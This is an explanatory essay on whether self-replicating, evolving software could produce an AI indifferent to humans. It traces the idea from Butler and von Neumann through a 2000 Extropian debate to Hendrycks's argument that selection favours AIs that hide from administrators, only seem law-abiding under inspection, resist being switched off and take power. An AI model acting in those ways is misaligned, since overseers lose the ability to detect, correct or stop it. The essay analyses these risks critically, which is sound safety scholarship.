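# Whether Self-Evolving Artificial Life Could Produce an AI Indifferent to Humans

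## Self-replicating programs, evolution and the question at issue

Artificial life is the study and making of systems that carry out processes of living things, such as reproduction and evolution. Most of these systems are software. The basic unit is the digital organism, a computer program that copies itself with occasional errors and competes with other programs for memory and processing time. Over time, variants that copy themselves faster or last longer become common and the rest disappear, whether or not any programmer wanted that result.

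On Earth, the same process acting on chemistry produced animals that plan and use tools. Since the 1980s, some transhumanists, biologists and artificial-life researchers have argued that software could evolve in a similar way. The question is whether a population of programs that copies itself, varies and competes for long enough, on enough hardware, could produce an intelligence that has no regard for people. The answer depends partly on how capable evolving software can become and partly on what goals an evolved intelligence would have, and both questions start from what natural selection requires.

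### The conditions for natural selection

Evolution by natural selection requires that things reproduce, that they vary, that offspring resemble their parents so that variations pass down (heredity), and that the variations affect fitness, which is the expected number of copies a variant leaves. Anything that gets copied and passes its variations on to the copies is a replicator, so a replicator need not be a cell or made of DNA. The economist Alfred Marshall recognized this around 1867 in a talk to a Cambridge debating club. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) recovered the talk for the history of the subject. Marshall imagined a machine that makes others like itself. The descendants "may vary slightly, owing to accidental circumstances, from the parent", and those that suit their surroundings best find fuel most easily and run longest. He concluded that natural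 selection would then be in full operation, by purely mechanical means.

In an invented example, a memory of 1,200 cells, each with room for one instruction, contains two kinds of program. The long kind has 40 instructions. The short kind has 20, because a copying error dropped 20 instructions that the program did not need. Copying one instruction takes one step of processor time, and every program gets 80 steps per generation, so a long program makes two copies of itself and a short one makes four. The copies go into a holding area. The machine then erases the parents and loads copies at random, regardless of kind, until the memory is full.

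The memory starts with 24 long programs and 12 short ones, which fill it exactly. The long programs make 48 copies in total, and so do the short ones. Because the holding area contains equal numbers of both, an average of 20 of each kind get back into memory. Two more rounds give the following results.

| Generation | Long programs | Short programs | Memory the short kind occupies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
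| Start | 24 | 12 | 20% |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 33% |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 67% |

In the first generation, a long program leaves 0.83 surviving copies on average and a short one leaves 1.67. By the third generation, the figures are 0.67 and 1.33. The long program's fitness has fallen by a fifth, even though its code is unchanged, because more of its competitors are now efficient short programs.

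The trend would stop if any one of these conditions were missing. Without the copying error, there would be 30 long programs in every generation. If the offspring of short programs had random lengths, short programs would not pass on their advantage. If short and long programs both made two copies, their numbers would rise and fall by chance.

Selection in this case favours brevity, which is far from intelligence. Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian mathematician and the first person to evolve anything on a computer, met the same limit. He began on graph paper with a row of squares holding whole numbers. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that a number *n* copied itself *n* squares to the left or right at each step, and that when two numbers landed on the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The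 system had all the Darwinian ingredients, but it adapted and then settled, and Barricelli complained that his numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. From 1953 he ran this version at night on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Groups of numbers that reproduced together formed spontaneously. Parasites appeared among them, as did groups that repaired damage, and over thousands of generations one dominant kind replaced another. So the four conditions are enough for adaptation, but how much complexity follows depends on the replicators' world. The answer to this report's question depends partly on whether any software world allows open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms.

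### Who does the selecting

Engineers have used evolution as a tool for decades, mostly in work that has little to do with survival. In an evolutionary algorithm, a person writes a scoring rule that determines which candidates become parents. Suppose the programmer of the 1,200-cell memory wants programs that sort lists. She runs all 36 on a hundred test lists, keeps the six that sort the most lists correctly, has her own software make six altered copies of each, and deletes everything else. The programs need no instructions for copying themselves, and their length no longer affects which ones she keeps unless she includes it in the score. If she dislikes the results, she can change the rule to select for something else in the next generation. According to *Digital Genesis* (2015), most research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s was of this practical kind.

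Self-replicating programs evolve without a scoring rule that the experimenter could edit. The programs that survive and keep copying themselves make up the next generation. The experimenter can change their environment (memory size, error rate, processor time) but must then wait to see which programs thrive. She does not even need to supply the first replicator. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which self-replicating programs arose from interacting pieces of random code, without any measure of fitness.

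Barricelli's experiments fell on both sides of this line. In 1959 and 1960, on an IBM 704 in New York, he had groups of numbers compete for a square by playing a simple board game called Tac Tix, reading sixteen of each group's numbers as its strategy. In several runs, a growing share of the population played with some skill. Results varied, and in at least one run a parasite evolved and halted the improvement. This experiment was closer to breeding than his 1953 runs because Barricelli had chosen the game and it could not evolve with the players, although nobody graded them individually.

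The argument about AI now uses the same division. In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as they do with wheat or dogs. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment, and whatever spreads best persists. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, their main critic, accepts the distinction, and writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

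Someone can have one of those controls without the other. In the 1,200-cell memory, nobody sets a criterion, but the owner of the computer decides how much room the programs have and can switch them off. Most experiments with digital organisms are mixed in this way. An AI company that copies whichever model customers like best has the opposite mix, since it controls the copying but leaves the criterion to the market. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore find the two scenarios useful but hard to use for governance until someone turns the boundary between them into measurable thresholds.

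### Indifferent, hostile and obedient

Here, an AI with "no regard for people" means only one that is goal-indifferent, with goals that give human welfare neither positive nor negative weight. Such an AI harms people only as a side effect or because they are in the way. A hostile AI places positive value on harming people. An obedient AI takes its goals from the people in charge of it, so how dangerous it is depends on what they order and how well they state it.

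Two of these figures appeared in fiction long before computers. The hostile robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) come to despise their masters and rise against them. The machines in George Eliot's last book (1879), which *Babbage Meets Darwin* discusses alongside Butler and Marshall, are indifferent. They supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and make people redundant and finally extinct without malice. They are also unconscious, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence", but this is separate from indifference, since a conscious AI could be indifferent to people and an unconscious one could be obedient.

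An AI's indifference would not protect people who occupy something it can use. Darwin, a contest between programs that researchers at Bell Laboratories devised in 1961, illustrates this on a small scale. Under the rules in Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971), each program tries to copy itself into free memory and, "as a means to this end", to destroy programs of other species. A program gains nothing from destroying others except the space this frees.

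Saying that a program in such a contest wants to spread confuses fitness with having a goal. Fitness is a statistic about a lineage. It measures how many copies a variant leaves in given surroundings, so it can change while the variant stays the same, as it did for the long programs in the table. A goal is something inside a single agent that steers what the agent does, so that when one route fails it tries another. The 20-instruction program has high fitness but no goals. Selection may in time build agents with goals, if having goals leads to more copies, but those goals need not be to make copies, nor need they be kind or cruel. Selection favours what spreads, but concluding that an evolved AI would seek power and ignore us requires a further argument about which goals selection tends to produce.

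In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that evolving AI could escape human control, that even deliberate breeding can go wrong, and that governments should act before the danger is obvious. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. Other doubts concern the evolution itself, and whether digital organisms could become intelligent with a feasible amount of computing.

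### From Butler to Langton

The worry is almost as old as Darwin's theory. Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer and later a novelist, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to a New Zealand newspaper on 13 June 1863. He proposed that machines had been selected for their usefulness to people, as animals and plants are shaped by natural selection. He expected machines to become our successors but to treat us well, as we treat horses and dogs, because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build their young. That would hold only until machines had reproductive organs of their own. In 2026 terms, he described a breeder scenario and saw how it might end, and his remedy was to destroy every machine immediately.

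In the late 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann treated the idea as an engineering problem. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, so one would expect machines that build machines to produce simpler and simpler ones, yet living things have grown more complex over time. Von Neumann proposed an explanation in lectures he gave in 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He argued that a machine needs some minimum number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions, to build others as complex as itself or more so, and that any machine below this threshold can build only simpler ones.

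Von Neumann's design has a builder that constructs whatever a coded description specifies, a copier that duplicates the description, and a controller that runs the two in turn. Given a description of itself, the machine produces a second machine with its own copy of the description. Heredity is possible because the description serves both as instructions to follow and as text to copy. A random change in the text appears in the offspring and in everything the offspring builds. If the change spoils the builder, copier or controller, the line usually dies out. But the description can also specify machinery that plays no part in copying, and changes to that part of the description can be passed on without harming reproduction. Von Neumann included the capacity for inheritable mutation in his definition of self-reproduction, partly to exclude growing crystals. He wanted such machines to lead to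 automata that could solve hard practical problems. The one version he worked out in detail needed about 200,000 cells on a grid, too many for any computer of his day, and nobody ran even a simplified form until 1995.

The Bell Laboratories game was much smaller and actually ran. Victor Vyssotsky proposed it one day in August 1961, Douglas McIlroy wrote the umpire program that night, and the players ran their programs in an arena of 10,000 memory locations. A program that could search, kill and reproduce took about 30 instructions. After a couple of weeks Robert Morris ended the contest with a species of 44 cells. Each individual remembered which point of attack had last worked, tried it on the next victim, switched to another when it failed, and passed the successful one to its offspring. The original flyer had described Darwin as a game of survival "and (hopefully) evolution". Programs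 reproduced and some did better than others, but the evolution came mostly from the players, who studied one another's code after every round and wrote new, better designs.

In Core War, which the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney presented in *Scientific American* in May 1984, two programs run in a circular memory of 8,000 addresses, each written to make the other fail. Their authors cannot intervene during a match.

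These games lacked variation that arises during copying and is inherited. Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist, had built very small self-reproducing patterns on a grid. He wrote that colonies of such patterns, once they varied, would supply "all of the raw material necessary for natural selection", in a passage reprinted in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024). Langton named the field of artificial life in 1986 and organised its first conference at Los Alamos the following year. Tierra and Avida, the best-known worlds of digital organisms, followed in the early 1990s. By 2000, subscribers to the Extropian mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, were arguing about what might happen if such evolution took place outside the laboratory.

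## The Extropian debate over AI evolved in the wild

The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to extend human life past its biological limits. The philosopher Max More started the movement in 1988 with a magazine, *Extropy*, whose first issue had a print run of fifty copies. A mailing list followed in 1991. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), an essay by an AI researcher who had spent a free trial month on the list, calls the Extropians' creed "libertarian transhumanism". Members wanted longer lives, smarter machines and the transfer of human minds into computers ("uploading"). Most also wanted little or no government, which made dangerous technology an awkward subject because the usual remedy is a government ban.

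The Extropians still took up the subject of AI that evolves on the internet, because many of them expected to live to see superhuman AI and a few were trying to build it. Wider concern about new technology had also grown. In April 2000, six months before the discussion began on their mailing list, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species.

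### Earlier warnings and welcomes

The fullest earlier warning came from within the field of artificial life. J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote it with the lawyer Alletta Belin for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's sixtieth birthday. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990) expected that within fifty to a hundred years, human-designed organisms would reproduce and evolve into forms different from their original ones.

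Farmer and Belin's closest example of artificial life was the computer virus. They listed eight properties of living things, and a virus had at least six. It copies itself, stores a description of itself and draws on its host's energy. But it lacked robustness to small changes in its code and, partly for that reason, could not evolve. A random change nearly always broke a virus, so viruses improved only when programmers rewrote them. Farmer and Belin thought that somebody would eventually write a virus that could evolve without such help, and that it would go far beyond its starting point. Responsible researchers kept their own digital organisms in specialised environments that gave them no access to the computer's operating system. Viruses were not confined in this way, and in 1988 one brought many American universities and laboratories to a standstill.

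They also estimated when computers would match the brain's raw power. Ten billion neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, total a trillion bits per second. Computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years, which put the date around 2025. If the estimate of the brain was a thousand times too low, the date would be only twenty years later. The software was much harder to predict, because ordinary programs are as brittle as viruses.

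Farmer and Belin thought artificial life would come whether or not anyone studied it, because there was money in it. They most feared its military use. Once self-reproducing weapons existed, it might be too late to dismantle them if people changed their minds, so Farmer and Belin wanted treaties first. But they also welcomed artificial life. They thought humans might become the first species to create its own successors, and that those successors could be wiser than their makers if humans did the job well. In their view, shunning artificial life without deeper thought showed a "shallow anthropocentrism".

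Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had fewer reservations. His book *Mind Children* (1988) treated intelligent robots as the offspring of human minds. *The Age of Robots* (1993) predicts that robots will roughly follow the path of animal intelligence, from reptile to mammal to primate, and reason like humans after about half a century. When the writer Mark Dery asked him that year what this would mean for society, Moravec answered that it hardly mattered what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel, who retells the exchange, acknowledges that Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

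Hugo de Garis was trying to build artificial brains by evolving neural circuits in hardware. He foresaw godlike machines, which he called artilects, short for artificial intellects, and expected a war between people who wanted to build them and people who wanted to stop them from being built. Subscribers to the Extropian list used "Artilect Wars" as shorthand for that kind of conflict.

### Why Leitl expected stealth and cunning

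The argument about evolved AI ran through September 2000 and into October. The most alarmed participant was Eugene Leitl, a subscriber in Munich interested in molecular circuitry. Leitl (2000) did not believe that anyone would write a superhuman intelligence by hand. He saw only two routes, reproducing the brain's development in a machine or breeding programs by evolution, and he thought evolution was much simpler. The most capable AI systems came from neither route. They are large neural networks, which engineers train by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers in small steps, a process that involves no reproduction.

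This mistake matters less than it might seem, because his argument is mainly about what happens after useful AI exists. Leitl pointed out that an AI good enough to trade on the markets, run a factory or drive a car would be worth a fortune, so people would soon make enormous numbers of copies. Nobody could contain them all, and nobody could predict their behavior, since a simple algorithm could do the work of any predictable intelligence. Given enough copies and enough time, some would reveal a hidden fault or mutate into something dangerous.

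On 4 October Leitl wrote that if such AI copies spread over the network without permission, system administrators would hunt them and take away their hardware. He said evolution under this pressure "selects for stealth, cunning" and the best possible use of processing time and bandwidth.

Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, exists in two forms, with 1,000 conspicuous copies and 10 well-hidden ones. Each week administrators delete 90% of the conspicuous copies and half of the hidden ones, and each survivor then becomes four copies. Over three weeks, the conspicuous form falls from 1,000 to 400, 160 and then 64, while the hidden form grows from 10 to 20, 40 and then 80. The hidden form is now more common, although no copy intends to hide.

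Hunting by administrators would readily favour programs that hide and use few resources. It is less likely to favour intelligence, because a worm can hide very well by being small and quiet. Leitl partly saw this difficulty. He had told another subscriber that a branching lineage will include creatures "dumb as dirt", and asked why anyone should expect a virtual ecology to move towards more intelligent players. The same doubt applies to his own fear. Hunting would produce an intelligent program only if intelligence hid it better than simplicity would, even after accounting for the extra computing that might give it away.

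Leitl thought the real danger came from military research, researchers such as de Garis, and renegade programmers who wrote worms that used evolutionary algorithms. He expected even these efforts to start slowly and require a lot of computing power, because self-modifying software must first become good at modifying itself. This difficulty is similar to the brittleness that Farmer and Belin had found in viruses.

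Goertzel had wondered in print whether AI agents might exchange encrypted messages about how to hasten the end of the human race. Leitl did not expect malice. He replied that the agents would do better to spend the time improving themselves, and that biology would then become obsolete as a side effect.

### Usefulness as the test of fitness

Goertzel also assumed that an AI's surroundings shape it, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In a message that Brian Atkins (2000) forwarded to the Extropians from another list, he argued that Internet AI would not grow up among predators and prey and so would have no inborn urge to aggression. Its fitness would be its usefulness to its human masters. He was more afraid of bad people using AI. *The Selfish Machine* reports that optimists still argue this way, holding that AI will lack a drive for dominance because natural selection did not make it.

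Selection can favor usefulness just as it can favor stealth. If owners decide which programs to run and copy, the programs that serve them best will multiply and replace those that hide from them. Leitl answered that computer security was already "a jungle out there". He thought that once AI was improving itself on the network, its former masters would no longer be the judges of anything. The two men agreed about how selection works but disagreed about who would control the copying, which is the difference between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios of 2026.

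The book excerpt that Goertzel attached to his message raises a problem for his own side. He was building AI agents called Webminds and proposed to make them compassionate by programming each one to become happier when it sensed that others were happy. But he saw that a single selfish agent in a compassionate community would have an advantage. Other people would notice and release selfish agents of their own, and the compassionate society would dissolve. A central authority could not prevent this, since nobody owns the internet. His remaining remedy was for compassionate agents to refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when this hurt them somewhat. That would reward selfish agents for faking compassion, and some harmless agents would be shunned too. So even in a network whose agents exist to serve people, agents can gain by deceiving one another. Goertzel still expected things to go well,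 because digital minds could change so much faster than human ones, though he called this an intuition. Leitl wanted "cold, hard numbers" and a great deal of modelling.

J. R. Molloy, another subscriber, wanted to leave less to the market. He proposed letting AIs compete for the right to reproduce, terminating any that seemed unfriendly and breeding from the rest. Molloy (2000) stressed that many stages of lesser ability would come before human-level AI, so unfriendly candidates could be culled while they were still weak. He thought that after many generations the surviving line would be more trustworthy than any human.

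Leitl asked how anyone would supervise a billion AIs or certify their behaviour in every possible situation, and whether Molloy had ever met a maltreated dog. The comparison is fair because dogs are the standard example of successful selective breeding, yet some of them bite. Culling removes only the unfriendliness that people can observe. Molloy's own half-joking version of the plan would have copied the AIs that "work hard at gaining your favor", which is a different trait from friendliness.

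### Design instead of evolution

Brian Atkins was director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a young organisation that hoped to build a safe superhuman AI before anyone built an unsafe one. He replied to Leitl that the institute should be the least of his worries, because it had no plans at that point to use evolutionary methods.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's research fellow, argued that evolution gave humans drives that had helped their ancestors reproduce, but that a mind designed by humans does not inherit those drives. When a subscriber suggested that an AI would naturally want independence, Yudkowsky (2000) replied that the subscriber had not explained how that desire would get into the program. He gave much the same reply to someone who expected AI to value diversity. By the same argument, an AI would not be kind by default. Yudkowsky said that if an AI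 is friendly, it is "Because the programming team put it there". A design team can at least try to make an AI friendly, whereas evolution keeps whatever traits spread. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has a section on selfishness as an evolved trait. By 2004 he was asking for a goal that stays constant while the AI rewrites itself, and his *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) names directed evolution as a method that does not keep the goal constant.

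Yudkowsky also wrote that, before the decisive step, the team would check how the AI's goals behaved and whether it twisted their suggestions. The AI would have to give reasonable answers in cases that nobody had specified. It would also have to change its own philosophy or architecture at least once, unaided, and remain friendly. These checks had to happen early because he thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could simply destroy a superintelligence.

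Leitl accepted that the institute was not much of a threat, since it had little money and a declared ban on evolutionary algorithms. But he thought that evolution might occur anyway. He warned that "Darwin really really wants to come in through every back door" if a program keeps rewriting pieces of itself.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI would split into many competing lines only if it had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at its own expense, since splitting would not help it to be friendly, to survive or to be happy. Leitl replied that no such drive was necessary, because anything that copies itself imperfectly while resources are limited is already under Darwinian selection, whatever its goals.

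Leitl was right about this, and the worm with two forms is an example. But his condition has two parts, and a capable AI could prevent one of them. If it checked every copy against the original and repaired the differences, selection would have no variation to act on. Leitl doubted that any system could keep this up everywhere and indefinitely. Self-improvement makes it harder still, because the AI is then changing itself on purpose and has to tell improvements from drift in its goals. The risk from selection is real, but only for AI that exists in many copies and lets them diverge.

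### Pre-emptive force and the "Turing Police"

On 29 September Yudkowsky started a new thread, *Eugene's nuclear threat*. His opening message quotes Leitl as saying that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat of Armageddon. It also quotes him as adding that he disliked where the logic was leading and that there must be a more constructive way out.

The debate took place on a quarrelsome mailing list, where Leitl also mocked Goertzel's prose line by line and Yudkowsky answered him with a *Calvin and Hobbes* strip. Leitl described the discussion as planning for a crisis decades away by people who, thankfully, were not in charge of anything. He wanted to keep unpopular options open and promised to drop them if they proved stupid. His first priority was to settle people in space, which would protect them against engineered disease and runaway nanomachines,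 though not against a superintelligence. When Brian Atkins remarked that there was no "Turing Police", a force like the one that restrains AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, Leitl answered, "Perhaps there should be one." He added that he was no good at politics and that the debate had driven him to a position he had never dreamt of holding.

The reasoning behind the rule was that a mistake by Leitl would kill some researchers for nothing, while a mistake by the researchers would kill everybody. Yudkowsky replied that Leitl's kind of mistake involves deliberate murder. He also argued that anyone who feared a technology could claim the same right to kill, and that he himself could have used it against Leitl for favouring nanotechnology over AI. He thought that one group would eventually build one mind, and that people would have to trust the engineers who understood it.

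Robin Hanson (2000), an economist at George Mason University, could not see why scientists deserved more confidence than the public. A week earlier, Yudkowsky had rejected the EarthWeb, an imagined network in which the public would pool its judgement through markets, because he thought crowds get emotional and make stupid mistakes. Samantha Atkins (2000), another participant, objected to Leitl on different grounds, arguing that culling research without public support or an agreed goal is dangerous in itself, while open research lets others spot dangerous work early. By then Leitl had narrowed his proposal to using law and force, for a limited time, against the most dangerous lines of research. He had already offered Yudkowsky a truce, saying he hoped they were both wrong.

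### Finney's five assumptions

The most useful message of the thread came from the programmer Hal Finney on 2 October. Finney (2000) listed what one must assume to get from somebody evolving a "wild" AI to the death of most of humanity:

1. The process produces some kind of AI.
2. The AI's self-improvement meets no bottleneck.
3. The superintelligent AI wants to wipe out humans.
4. It succeeds.
5. This is a bad thing.

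The first four assumptions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen. If, for illustration, each has an even chance once the ones before it have come true, the chance of catastrophe is one in sixteen. With six billion people alive in 2000, the expected loss is still 375 million lives, so a long list of assumptions does not make the danger negligible. But somebody who bombed every project with those odds would be killing people needlessly fifteen times out of sixteen. Finney himself used the list to argue against taking drastic action based on distant extrapolations, and did not claim to have shown that the danger was unreal.

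He doubted that the process would start because decades of effort had failed to produce anything near human-level AI. That reason is weaker now, but progress by other methods does not show that evolution in the wild would produce such an AI. That would depend on whether digital organisms keep producing new abilities and on how much computing they need. Molloy thought the computing need would be easy to meet, because digital generations take microseconds, while those of living things take days or years. Leitl, despite his alarm, told him to do the calculation. In a passage that Molloy quotes, Leitl says that it would take far more than a few minutes unless evolution started well above the primeval slime.

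The bottleneck in the second assumption was understanding. Finney suggested that a smarter brain is also more complex, and that its complexity might grow faster than its intelligence, making each improvement harder to find than the last. Molloy objected that a smarter brain is better at finding improvements. Finney could grant that, since his point was about whether complexity grows faster than intelligence. The argument applies less to natural selection, which works without any understanding of what it changes. But selection can also stall, as it did when Barricelli's numbers adapted and then settled.

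Finney and Molloy agreed on the fourth assumption. Intelligence is an advantage, but there are many cases in history and evolution where it did not decide the outcome, and a program has no body. To outlast people, it would have to keep its machines powered and repaired without them. It would need some way to act on the physical world to displace them, and Extropians most readily thought of molecular nanotechnology.

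The third assumption, that an evolved AI would want to exterminate people, is stronger than the case for alarm requires. Finney called it a leap, since the AI might turn out friendly or might find people useful, as the hidden superintelligences do in Greg Bear's novel *Moving Mars*. But a few weeks earlier, another subscriber had asked what motive an AI could have for going to such trouble, and Yudkowsky had answered "None." He worried instead about an AI that saw no particular difference between people and other matter and used people for "spare parts".

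Leitl had reached the same conclusion through game theory. Cooperation arises among agents that meet repeatedly, recognise one another and gain from the exchange. A superintelligence would gain nothing measurable from dealing with people, just as a householder gains nothing from an ant colony three streets away. Leitl concluded that, for such an AI, people would be "either hostile, or insignificant".

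So two weaker conditions can replace Finney's third: the AI is goal-indifferent, and something it does takes away what people need to live. The second condition is needed because indifference alone usually does no harm. People are indifferent to ants, but endanger them when they want the ground for a building. Indifference also changes the fourth assumption, because an AI that isn't trying to kill anyone doesn't have to succeed at a plan to do so. It needs only enough physical reach for its side effects to be deadly.

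### Whether replacement would be bad

Finney raised his last assumption almost as an afterthought, but it drew some of the strongest replies. He distinguished between mindless "gray goo", a mass of self-copying nanomachines, destroying humanity and a curious, exploring superintelligence replacing it. He said people justify killing less intelligent creatures every time they eat meat. He did not say that humanity should be replaced, but he wrote that, seen from far enough away, replacing it with something more aware and more conscious "may not be entirely evil".

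Samantha Atkins thought this was as bad as it gets. She argued that humans are themselves a curious, exploring form of life, and that declaring them obsolete because something thinks faster is its own kind of chauvinism. She also rejected the appeal to eating animals, saying that she and others had at times given up meat because eating it seemed barbaric. She wanted humanity to be transformed, not ended, and asked what framework could let anyone step outside humanity and call its destruction acceptable.

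Hanson replied that any framework would do if it values things for something other than human DNA. If awareness or happiness is what matters, he argued, AIs might have more of it, and the only way to avoid valuing them for it is to declare in advance that only humans count. When she asked how this would benefit humans, Hanson compared it with having children, helping distant foreigners and caring for animals. He said people benefit from helping creatures they respect and care about, and AIs could be among them.

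Leitl saw a difference between AIs and children, writing that "Our children won't eat us". He thought it would make sense for people and AIs to treat one another well if AI grew slowly, but that people would be "reabsorbable scaffold" if it grew fast. He recommended caution until someone knew which would happen. Hanson agreed that caution was warranted, though he expected slow growth. He still held that if one thing must die for another to be born, it is not obvious which to prefer.

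Molloy said that the winners would settle the morality of the outcome, as they always do. That predicts who will judge the outcome, but leaves open whether it will be good. The following year, Hans-Georg Michna's lecture *Transition* (2001), given at a transhumanist conference in Berlin, claimed that nobody can prevent the change. This leaves the same question open, because an inevitable outcome can still be terrible.

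Hanson's point about DNA shows that a world of AIs could in principle be better than a world of people. It does not show that killing the people would be an acceptable way to get there, since most of those who value awareness or happiness also object to killing those who have it. The comparison with children fails here because children take their parents' place without needing to kill them.

A deeper problem is that nothing in the evolutionary argument leads to the successor that Finney described. As administrators hunt them, Leitl's programs evolve to be hard to find and to use few computing resources, but the deletions don't favour programs that are curious or capable of joy. In 1879, George Eliot had already imagined machines without consciousness inheriting the Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this possibility a few years after the thread in *The Future of Human Evolution*,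 arguing that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent forms while gradually eliminating everything that people care about. Farmer and Belin had also hoped for glorious successors, but only if people shaped them well, which nobody does when programs evolve in the wild.

In this case, Finney's fifth assumption is the safest of the five. Someone could reject it only if they thought the outcome justified the deaths of everyone alive, and trusted that whatever spreads best will also be worth having. Hanson's argument is still strong for a slow succession, where people live out their lives and have a say in what comes after them, because neither belief is needed there.

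## The case that evolving AI is a coming threat

Goertzel was reassured by the idea that AIs would multiply according to how useful they were to people, but Dan Hendrycks (2023) finds much the same idea alarming in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues that companies and armed forces will spread AIs that deceive people and take power from them, because each will choose the AI that serves it best. Buying, copying and upgrading AIs is enough for this to happen, without anyone releasing a worm.

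### Competition as natural selection

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, as competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which AIs survive. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that AI development lacks the special conditions that led to cooperation among ants. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish and take little interest in human values. Even if some developers built altruistic AIs, he argues, others would build less altruistic ones that outcompeted them.

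Hendrycks argues that selection applies to AI because AI meets three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: variation, retention (a looser word for heredity) and differences in fitness. AIs vary because customers want different things, so companies adapt them to many tasks. New versions resemble old ones even when a company trains a model from scratch, because it reuses the designs, data and training environments that worked last time. Some versions also spread further than others. These conditions are easier to meet than the ones in Barricelli's experiments, since nothing has to copy itself. They also hold for web browsers, which Hendrycks offers as an example. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology behind Chrome. Selection did not make browsers dangerous to their users, so the case that AI is a threat has to rest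 on which traits selection would favor in AI.

Hendrycks thinks natural selection among AIs would reward being useful, but also seeming useful, being hard to switch off and gaining influence. In his fictional illustration, an AI produces good advertisements for a year, so its managers give it vaguer instructions and stop checking its work. Other AIs get bank accounts and the power to hire staff. Companies that refuse to do the same fall behind. Some firms also replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and the AIs with the weaker rule do better because they have more options.

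The mathematics behind this is the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of *w*. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures change during copying, where Δz is how much an individual's copies differ from it in the trait. Hendrycks relies on the equation because it doesn't involve genes.

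Suppose that companies run 100 agents, 10 of which are lax about the law. In each round, companies replace every strict agent with two copies and every lax one with three, because lax agents earn more. The lax share rises from 10% to 14% after one round and to 86% after ten. If developers also inspect the new copies and retrain one in three of the lax ones to be strict, selection still adds 4.3 percentage points to the lax share in the first round, but retraining removes 4.8, so the share falls to 9.5%. The equation therefore allows retraining to outweigh selection. Whether it does depends on how many lax agents developers can find, and Hendrycks expects them to miss many, because agents that only seem law-abiding also pass inspection.

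In this argument, an AI behaves selfishly if it spreads its own information at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks compares such an AI to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and the parasite. An AI that takes a person's job is often selfish by this definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop AIs that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to understand.

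This definition of selfishness is so wide that it covers much successful labour-saving software, which makes it easy to show that selection favours selfish AI. But Hendrycks also concludes that the winning AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, and that does not follow from the definition. An AI that displaces a worker on its owner's orders may still obey its owner in everything. To show that selection favours goal-indifferent AI, Hendrycks would also have to show that AIs that don't care about people get copied more than AIs that do the same work and do care.

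If that step holds, selection would also offer a possible explanation of why an AI would try to preserve itself, which other arguments for dangerous AI lack. Theorists have long held that an AI with almost any aim will seek instrumental goals such as resources and continued existence. *Instrumental succession* objects that this reasoning presupposes an AI that already has a fixed goal or some disposition to preserve itself, and that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which such drives arise. Selection could be that mechanism, because AIs that are hard to switch off tend to stay in use, whatever makes them so.

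Hendrycks uses the history of AI to argue that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, overtook typical human players in about two hours and could master other games, but its reasoning was far more obscure. Large language models then gained abilities that their developers had not planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weak evidence about selfishness, because a system can become harder to understand without becoming more inclined to spread itself.

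He also answers people who would welcome AI successors, as some Extropians did. In his view, they confuse evolution with progress. Evolution produces arms races that waste resources and cause suffering, and AIs caught in one could suffer too. He argues that going slowly makes sense even for someone who wants AI to settle the universe, because delay would lose at most a few galaxies a year, while rushing risks ruining the whole future.

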